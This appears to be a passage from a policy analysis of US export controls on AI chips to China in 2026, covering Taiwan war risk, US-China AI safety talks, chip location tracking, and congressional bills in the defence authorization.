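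Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island. Before the controls, a war that stopped TSMC's factories would have deprived both China and the United States of these chips. Now it would mainly hurt the United States, which receives most of them. If Beijing came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power and that America was winning, it might see a blockade or an attack as a way to prevent that. On this view, selling China chips gives it a reason to leave the factories alone.

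The argument is plausible but incomplete. China still gets many less advanced chips from Taiwan, and a war would put the rest of its trade at risk. China would also be unlikely to capture working factories, since they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since long before anyone made AI chips there, mostly for reasons of nationalism and military position. The controls could also help deter an attack if they keep China's armed forces weaker, which was one of Washington's original aims.

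The absence of a war since 2022 is very weak evidence about whether the controls made one more likely. Suppose the yearly chance of war was 1% without the controls and 2% with them. The chance of four peaceful years would then be 96% without them and 92% with them. Peace would have been very likely even if the controls had doubled the risk, although over several decades that doubling could matter more than any other effect of the controls.

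### ChatGPT, profit and older rivalry

The main rival explanation is that the race would have sped up anyway. ChatGPT was released less than two months after the first chip rule, so either event could have caused any rise in AI spending since late 2022. ChatGPT is the better explanation for spending in the United States, because the controls did not stop anyone there from buying chips.

Spending on chip factories supports this. In 2025, purchases of chipmaking equipment were flat in China but rose by 90% in Taiwan, mostly because of demand for AI. Taiwan, where purchases grew fastest, supplies Nvidia's customers, who were seeking profit.

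Ambitions that predated the controls drove much of China's AI effort. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes the country's rise in AI to state support, strong technology companies, a large scientific workforce, plentiful data and a vast home market. China had all of these, and the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, before the controls began in October 2022. But these factors explain less well why equipment purchases surged and buyers switched to Chinese AI chips. Both changes followed the controls, as one would expect if buyers feared losing their suppliers.

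The answer also depends on whether speed means China's progress toward making its own AI chips or the progress of its models. The controls probably brought forward the day when China can make AI chips without foreign help, perhaps by years, though nobody has a reliable estimate. But they also delayed Chinese models by a few months. Without the controls, Chinese developers would have had more Nvidia chips and better models, and American companies would have had a closer rival to cite as a reason to move faster. The race could easily have been faster in the 2020s as a result, with China less self-sufficient in chips in the 2030s.

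## Do the controls help or hinder an agreement with China?

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe want the United States and China to agree on limits to how powerful AI systems can become. The chip controls could help, because China wants them loosened and because enforcing them requires ways of tracking chips that an agreement would also need. They could also hinder an agreement by convincing Beijing that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. So far they seem to have made little difference. The two governments have begun talks on AI risk and announced a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has agreed to limit the models it builds. Washington has instead used its controls to bargain for revenue and rare earths.

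### What could Washington trade?

Under the basic bargain, both countries would accept a cap on training runs, or outside tests of their most capable models, and the United States would let China buy better chips. China still wants looser chip controls, which were among Xi Jinping's top requests when he visited Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

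It is less clear how much China would give in return. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds up its own chip industry. Beijing was itself holding back H200 imports, so offering more of them would probably gain the United States very little. China would value Blackwell chips, chipmaking machines or the right to rent large clusters abroad more highly, but giving up any of these would also reduce the US lead by more.

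If the United States traded chips for a promise from China to test its models, China could abandon the promise at any time, and the United States could not take back the chips it had already shipped. Washington could reduce this problem by releasing chips in yearly batches and stopping if China broke the terms.

But Washington has already used some of its leverage on other things. In 2025 it linked H20 licences to a deal on rare earth magnets, and suspended the affiliates rule in return for a pause in China's newest mineral controls. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said in September 2026 that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House answered that it had the most rigorous controls in modern history, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Even if the White House is right, Washington cannot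 trade a concession for a safety test if it has already traded it for magnets. Beijing has also learned that it can win concessions by restricting minerals, which it may well find easier than admitting inspectors.

Some supporters of talks would rather not trade chip access for safety commitments. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. Each country would take precautions for its own reasons, whether or not the other did the same. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, also wants to keep them out of the safety talks, though he hopes the talks will lead to some constraints on both countries' AI.

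This would protect the talks from trade disputes. It would also rule out the most ambitious goals, because a government that takes only the precautions it would take anyway will not agree to a long pause it would refuse to begin alone.

### Chatham House's objection

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, questions whether chips will remain a chokepoint. It cites smuggling, methods that get more out of each chip, and the growing value of small models that can be deployed widely. It compares the chip trade with the spyware trade, where brokers and resellers have reportedly helped the industry expand despite regional controls.

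It proposes instead that the United States and its partners govern AI in layers. They could set thresholds for training compute, restrict what people can ask a model to do and at what scale, and check who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Evading all three would take a country far more effort than evading one.

Despite its title, the article is about whether controls can hold China back, and it does not consider trading them for a safety agreement. Its argument still implies that Washington should trade its leverage soon if that leverage is fading. But the leverage seems to be fading slowly, since Huawei's output in 2026 has only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

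Chatham House's point that Washington has often changed its chip policy is stronger. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to discount an offer to supply chips for ten years if the next president or Congress could withdraw it.

### Do the controls make chips easier to count?

Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would need to know where the large clusters are. Training a frontier model may take as many as 100,000 GPUs. China's chip stock at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, could fill at most 19 clusters of that size. Without controls, China might have had the equivalent of 5 million, enough to fill 50.

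But the controls mostly changed who bought the chips, since Nvidia could sell to Americans what it could not sell to China. The American stock of about 16 million chips could fill 160 clusters of 100,000 chips each, and an agreement that bound both countries would have to cover those too. The number of sites to inspect worldwide would be much the same as without the controls.

The controls have also made part of China's stock of AI chips harder to find. About a third of it was smuggled in, and the people who supplied those chips have a strong reason to hide them from American inspectors. An agreement might need an amnesty for chips that their owners declare.

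### How location verification works

The Chip Security Act, which senators have agreed to add to the annual defence bill, would create one tool that an agreement with China could use. Senator Tom Cotton's version would require advanced chips to carry a location-tracking mechanism, according to Roll Call. Exporters would also have to report if someone diverted a chip from its intended location or tampered with it.

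One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server whose position is known:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so

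greatest possible distance in kilometres = 300 × (reply time in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip that is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, so it is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, which are both more than 1,900 kilometres away. A reply from Hainan would take at least about 13 milliseconds, however good the connection.

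A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot speed it up, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Replies to several servers narrow down the chip's location, because it must lie within the maximum distance from each one.

In practice, signals move through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, take indirect routes and wait in network equipment. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be. The method can therefore often show which country a chip is in, but rarely which building. Near a border, it needs servers close by. For example, timing from a server in Singapore could not distinguish a chip in Hanoi from one in southern China.

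The method also depends on the secret key, because anyone who extracts it can use a cheap computer in Malaysia to respond for a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may be broken or unplugged, but investigators would still know which chips to look for. Regular checks might have shown within days which of the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites were still responding from Malaysia.

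### What a location does not prove

Timing can show where a chip is, but not who is using it or whether it is training a model or running one. A Chinese company that rented 100,000 chips in Malaysia would pass every location check. The method also could not show whether several thousand chips in the same area were working together on one training run.

An agreement that capped training runs would therefore need other tools, such as inspections, records of what chips have computed, or hardware that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data, like the design BIS asked about in 2023. Location checks would give inspectors an initial list of chips, but it would omit older chips and any Huawei chips that lacked the mechanism.

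China would also have to accept the mechanism, and its regulators already distrusted Nvidia's H20. American technology industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council told congressional leaders that the bill would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted", Roll Call reports. The companies they represent also want to avoid the cost and the lost sales, but Chinese buyers could well react as the groups predict.

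The physics would work equally well for both sides. China could run its own servers near American data centres, and Huawei could build the same function into its chips. But under the Act, the United States alone would decide which locations were allowed. Even if the tool were technically ready for an agreement, it might be the wrong one to propose to Beijing because Americans had built it to police Chinese purchases.

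### Would easing the controls make a pause more likely?

Some people who take superintelligence seriously argue that Washington should ease the controls because superintelligence may be near. They think the right response is an international pause, and that rivalry between the United States and China is the main obstacle to one. They therefore want the two governments to build trust and avoid hostile acts, above all in AI. They also argue that denying China chips makes sense only if one is confident that American superintelligence would turn out well, and they see no basis for that confidence.

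They also doubt that China would accept a permanently inferior position. Its government teaches that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century because it was technologically backward. A pause would therefore have to set the same ceiling for both countries. Since China is behind, the United States would have to stop and let China catch up, and more effective controls would increase the lead Americans had to give up.

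On this view, the same reason may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviets had roughly caught up. The history is mixed, because the two countries agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the American arsenal was several times larger. But that treaty did not limit either country's arsenal.

If export controls lengthen the American lead, they could make China keener on a pause and the United States more reluctant, because the country that is behind has more to gain from stopping the race than the one ahead. In September 2026 Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", Roytburg reports, while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control. If Washington is the more reluctant of the two, a longer American lead could make a pause less likely even if it did not harm trust.

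Supporters of the controls usually reply that the US and Chinese governments probably won't agree to a pause with or without the controls, and that the controls help if there is no agreement. Someone can distrust developers in both countries and still prefer that fewer of them reach dangerous capabilities early.

A little algebra shows what divides the two sides. Let V be the amount by which a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe, and b the amount by which the controls cut it if there is no pause. Let p be the chance of a pause with the controls in place, and q the chance if Washington eases them. Easing is the better choice if

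(q − p) × V > (1 − p) × b.

Suppose that the chance of a pause is 5% with the controls, and that a pause would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. These numbers are only illustrations. If the controls cut the risk by half a point, easing them is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a pause by more than

0.95 × 0.5 ÷ 20 ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

If the controls cut the risk by two points, the chance of a pause has to rise by 9.5.

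If the controls do little good, even a small increase in the chance of a pause would justify giving them up, so a pause being unlikely is not enough reason to keep them. But there is little evidence that easing them would increase that chance at all. China did not respond warmly when Washington allowed H20 and H200 sales, though that was a poor test of goodwill because American officials openly wanted the sales to keep China dependent.

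The same people also argue that, if superintelligence is far off, the controls leave China with less to lose by attacking a neighbour. Washington normally reserves its harshest trade restrictions for outcasts such as Russia, and fear of joining them discourages other countries from starting wars. That fear is weaker if China faces such restrictions anyway. The controls do weaken this deterrent somewhat, but most of China's trade is still open, and full sanctions would cost it far more than the loss of advanced chips.

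### What the talks have produced

President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. The main meetings since then have dealt with AI risk and with chips as follows:

| Meeting | AI risk | Chips and related controls |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | First talks, no agreement | No change |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | US tightened its controls two weeks later |
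| Busan, October 2025 (Trump and Xi) | No commitment | US suspended its affiliates rule, and China its newest mineral controls |
| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Agreement to start a dialogue | US had licensed H200s, but China was not letting them in |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Dialogue and incident channel | Xi wanted looser controls, but the US announced none |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Understanding on military AI, undefined "minimum guardrails" | H200 stayed the best chip China could buy |

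According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Geneva meeting went badly partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They also point out that the 2024 nuclear statement was not a formal agreement. Each government already thought it wise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and the two sides negotiated only when and how to say so.

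MacCarthy and Schonander trace the 2026 revival of US-China AI talks to Anthropic's April 7 announcement of its bug-finding model, Mythos. In May, Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing but signed nothing (Stan 2026).

In September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Both governments then confirmed they would set up a channel for this and continue the dialogue. The White House said the two leaders had adopted Trump's term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI".

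More importantly, neither government has explained which incidents would count, as Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November, they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

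Dario Amodei had proposed a more demanding sequence to the UN Security Council that week. Governments would first agree on something small, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The US and China went straight to a two-country alert system, which requires neither to give anything up.

At Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. Such a commitment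 could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it does not limit how capable either country's models become.

This record counts against the strongest claim about trust, that controls make cooperation impossible. The nuclear statement came after two years of chip controls, and the understanding at Shenzhen came only days after Washington announced its remote-access rule. But these commitments all required little of either side, and a pause would require far more trust than a telephone line.

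The controls seem to have damaged trust in American safety proposals. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and they predicted still tighter controls, according to Asia Times (2026). At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg took as a criticism of the chip controls. After four years of controls, China is likely to see a proposal to cap training runs as a way to deny it technology.

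The idea that the United States could trade looser chip controls for AI safety commitments from China is largely untested. There is no public sign that the United States ever offered to loosen a chip control in return for a limit on Chinese models, or that China offered such a limit. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.

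## How much of the AI risk concern survived in the law?

Very little of the concern about AI risk survived in the law. A policy on catastrophic AI risk would probably contain at least six kinds of measure. The United States has one in force at the federal level, a limit on who can obtain large amounts of computing power, and it applies mainly to China. Congress is close to tightening that limit with bipartisan support, but it has passed no binding safety rules for American developers. There is little sign that the chip controls took the place of such rules, since the White House has resisted both.

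### What a policy on catastrophic risk would contain

A government trying to prevent a catastrophe would want to know who has a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, and to be able to stop someone from getting one. It would require developers to guard their models' weights, test whether a model could help design a pathogen or escape their control, and report dangerous behavior by a model. These duties would matter most for American companies, because they train the most capable models. Any limits shared with China would also need a way for each country to check that the other was complying.

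The table compares this list with federal law, leaving state laws aside. The last column covers three chip bills that Congress may soon pass.

| Measure | Did any chip rule include it? | In force in December 2026? | Would the three bills add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who obtains large compute | Yes, every main rule since October 2022 | Yes, mainly for China | Yes, stricter limits for China |
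| Protection of model weights | Yes, the January 2025 diffusion rule | No, apart from a licence condition for some H200 buyers | No |
| Safety testing of models | No | No | No |
| Reporting of AI incidents | No, only of stolen chips | No | No, only of diverted chips |
| Limits on what US developers train | No | No | No |
| International verification | No | No | No, though the US would track exported chips |

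Two of the rules came close to these measures. The January 2026 rule requires an American laboratory to test H200s before they go to China, but the laboratory only checks the chips' speed, not what a model trained on them can do. The diffusion rule would have required approved American cloud companies to keep half their computing power in the United States, but it would not have limited what they trained there.

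Even the limit on compute depends more on a country's relations with Washington than on the size of its clusters. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence. Eighteen months earlier, the diffusion rule had given the UAE a basic quota of about 50,000 H100s over three years.

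A model trained in Abu Dhabi could be as dangerous as one trained in Shenzhen, and American law doesn't require anyone to test either. A defender of the change could say that it still matters who owns a cluster, because a friendly government is more likely to guard its data centres and let American officials inspect them. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, where no chip rule limits what developers do with it.

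### The wording of the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) increasingly cited catastrophic risk as a reason for its controls until January 2025, and did so less afterwards. BIS (2023) said its October 2023 rules would make it harder for China to get technology "to modernize its military capabilities". By December 2024, it was also warning that AI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction.

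The diffusion rule went furthest in addressing AI risk. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said it was meant to keep advanced AI "out of the hands of malicious actors", while giving access to those who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". A year later, in the H200 rule, BIS mostly sought to protect American supply and keep the chips from military users. The earlier worry survived only in a condition that buyers must not use the chips for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

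When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the remote-access rule in November 2026, it used "super intelligence" as a new name for advanced AI hardware, not to return to the subject of AI risk. The announcement's title refers to "American Super Intelligence Technology", and its first paragraph to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Superintelligence usually means AI that nobody has built yet, but BIS describes the United States as already the global leader in "super intelligence technology". According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips and computers listed under codes 3A090 and 4A090, which BIS was already using for advanced AI hardware.

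"SI" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and others are starting to use it. In December Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, called his AI Overwatch Act "SI Overwatch", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

BIS said it wanted to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) also describes the rule as closing a loophole for Chinese companies. BIS added that the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate business, which would be an odd aim if the agency thought the technology might escape human control. Its stated reasons did not concern superintelligence in the usual sense, and it did not mention accidents, loss of control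 or safety tests.

A three-paragraph announcement is weak evidence of everything officials were thinking, and the Treasury Department and National Security Council, which wrote the rule, may have had other concerns. The rule itself is better evidence. It requires a data centre to get a licence based on where its customers have their headquarters, regardless of what they are training.

Members of Congress are blunter. When Senator Jim Banks introduced his bill in April, he said America was in "an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party" (*Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026). The bill's full title includes the phrase "Weaponizable Advanced Technology" (*AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026*, American Institute of Physics, 2026). The bill would also have the Commerce Department write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

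Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its December 3 hearing by predicting "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix's transcript. He used "control" to mean control by one country rather than another. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the more a team minds losing, the fewer precautions its rival can take without falling behind, so Scott's language could add to the danger if Beijing believes it.

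### Three bills in the defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so members like to attach measures to it that might fail alone. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the one for fiscal year 2027:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.
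- Under the Chip Security Act, advanced AI chips sent to other countries would need location tracking or some form of inventory check.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Congress had not passed the defence bill as of December 7, when IANS reported that Banks was urging the Senate to pass it. The House had approved its $1.15 trillion version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Armed Services Committee had passed a separate version by October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Both chambers still have to vote on a combined text before it goes to Trump.

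On December 3, Tim Scott gave the leaders the last approval they needed, shortly before his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It was the first time he had signalled support for the bills, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed at this stage a year earlier. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. Banks, who sponsored that bill too, says its core principles went into the January 2026 H200 rule, which does give American customers priority. So a chip bill can fail in Congress and still shape the controls, though officials can withdraw a rule much more easily than Congress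 can repeal a law.

The AI Overwatch Act is partly a response to that weakness. Its ban on Blackwell sales matches the Trump administration's current policy, but for 18 months no president could lift it alone. If it became law in December 2026, it would last until about June 2028. Until then, Trump would have to go back to Congress before trading Blackwells for rare earths or for limits on Chinese models.

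Weaker chips such as the H200 would stay on sale under tighter conditions. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reproduces his office's summary. Before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not:

- reduce American supply or divert the world's chip factories from other orders;
- break existing limits on users and uses; or
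- help unauthorised people use the chips remotely.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar the Commerce Department from giving blanket approvals and give Congress 30 days to block a licence. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) adds that trusted American companies would get a fast track for exports to allies. None of the bill's certifications concerns what a buyer's models can do or how well the buyer protects them.

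The MATCH Act is the closest of the three to what Khan and Flynn recommended at CSET in 2020, since they also wanted allied countries to deny China chipmaking machines. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to allow servicing with American permission. China will provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist.

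### Who supports the controls

The largest group of supporters wants to keep China militarily weaker. It includes the Republican senators Jim Banks, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, and FDD Action, the lobbying partner of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. When the three bills entered the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which Banks's office posted, called it "a big win for China hawks".

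Chalfant (2026) reports in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, pressed House leaders in August to keep the bills in. Their letter called dominance in advanced AI chips "a national and economic security imperative". Some critics of the administration would go further. Lawfare describes an argument for ending all AI chip exports to China because nobody can keep the chips from its military.

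Politicians also have an electoral reason to support the controls, which are fairly popular. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, published on December 3, 57% of Americans favoured strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips, and 36% opposed them. Two days later, Banks told an audience that "over 60 per cent" were against such sales. He may have been thinking of another question in the survey, on which 64% said trade policy should prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI over American companies' sales.

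Democrats have their own reasons for supporting the bills. Elizabeth Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto were among the first cosponsors of the AI Overwatch Act, and Warren backs all three bills. She argues that Huang and his friends in the administration are making money from chip sales at the country's expense, which lets her attack Nvidia and Trump together. Republicans have become more willing to join in since reports that Megaspeed may have diverted chips to China. In November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment".

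Groups that want stronger safeguards on AI belong to the same coalition but often use the hawks' language. In Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, one such group, welcomed the three bills as a step towards "protecting America's competitive edge in AI". That is a sensible way to address Republican senators, but it gives them no reason to limit American developers. Anthropic supports the controls for both safety and national security reasons, and would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

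### Who opposes them

Nvidia has had the most money at stake. Banks told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia has much less to lose now that it has stopped shipping licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. On November 30 it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Banks asked Huang why he was "now" in favour of the bill he had once fought. Nvidia gains little by opposing location tracking in this position, and it needs to repair its reputation in Congress.

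The White House and the wider technology industry opposed the bills in August, according to Chalfant. David Sacks, a White House adviser, had argued that selling chips would hold back Huawei. Trump also has a practical reason to dislike the bills, because they would restrict his use of chip licences to raise revenue and bargain with Beijing. The administration accepts some controls, since it issued the remote-access rule in November, but it seems to prefer those it can change by itself.

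Other opponents object both to the chip measures and to their inclusion in a defence bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asked for a defence bill without them because he thought they would harm the American chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

"America must win the global AI competition," Huang told the senators, who plainly agreed. He thinks the country wins if the world builds its AI on American chips, while they think it wins if China has fewer of them. Neither camp says much about the objection that matters most for catastrophic risk, which is that the controls might feed a dangerous race.

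### Did the controls crowd out rules for American developers?

People who worried about AI catastrophe may have taken the one binding measure they could get. Senators can vote to keep chips from China without believing in superintelligence. Warren made a similar point at the hearing, saying that whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had met no American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. Chinese buyers also have less influence in Congress than American developers, who have employees, investors and lobbyists.

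Critics argue that this success had drawbacks. Advocates have limited time and goodwill, and using them on chips left less for safety tests. A member who has voted to restrict China can tell worried voters that Congress has acted on AI. A senator who has said for years that America must win a race will find it awkward to vote to slow American companies down.

Warren supports both chip controls and domestic rules, which counts against the critics' view that the two compete in this way. In the same opening statement she said "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants both. Scott and Banks fit the critics' account better, since they talk of leadership and dominance, but nothing suggests that either would have supported limits on American developers without the chip controls.

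It is more telling that chip controls and domestic AI rules seem to share opponents. If the controls were an easy substitute for domestic rules, people who dislike such rules should welcome them. The White House opposed the three chip bills in August, a year after its AI Action Plan had tried to discourage states from regulating AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who cited China in September as a reason not to pause AI development, was one of the two leaders the conservative groups thought they had to press over the bills. The Action Plan does offer some evidence that the controls are a substitute, because it combined stricter enforcement of them with less regulation at home.

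In October 2026, while the bills to restrict China's access to chips were waiting in the defence bill, senators from both parties also proposed new oversight of American AI developers. Their bill would have the secretary of defense create reporting requirements for large AI contractors and issue voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would require far less of those companies than the AI Overwatch Act would of chip exporters, because it covers only military contractors and is partly voluntary.

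The displacement would not have to be complete to matter. Suppose that the controls cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, and that a law requiring American developers to test their models would cut it by five. The controls would then do more harm than good if they lowered the chance of such a law by more than

0.5 ÷ 5 = 10 percentage points.

These numbers are only illustrative, but a rule for the companies that build the most capable models could plausibly do much more good than a rule for the companies behind them. Nothing members of Congress did in 2026 suggests a loss as large as ten points. The race argument may still reduce support for a later bill that would slow American developers, because the bill's supporters would have to explain why winning the race is no longer the goal.
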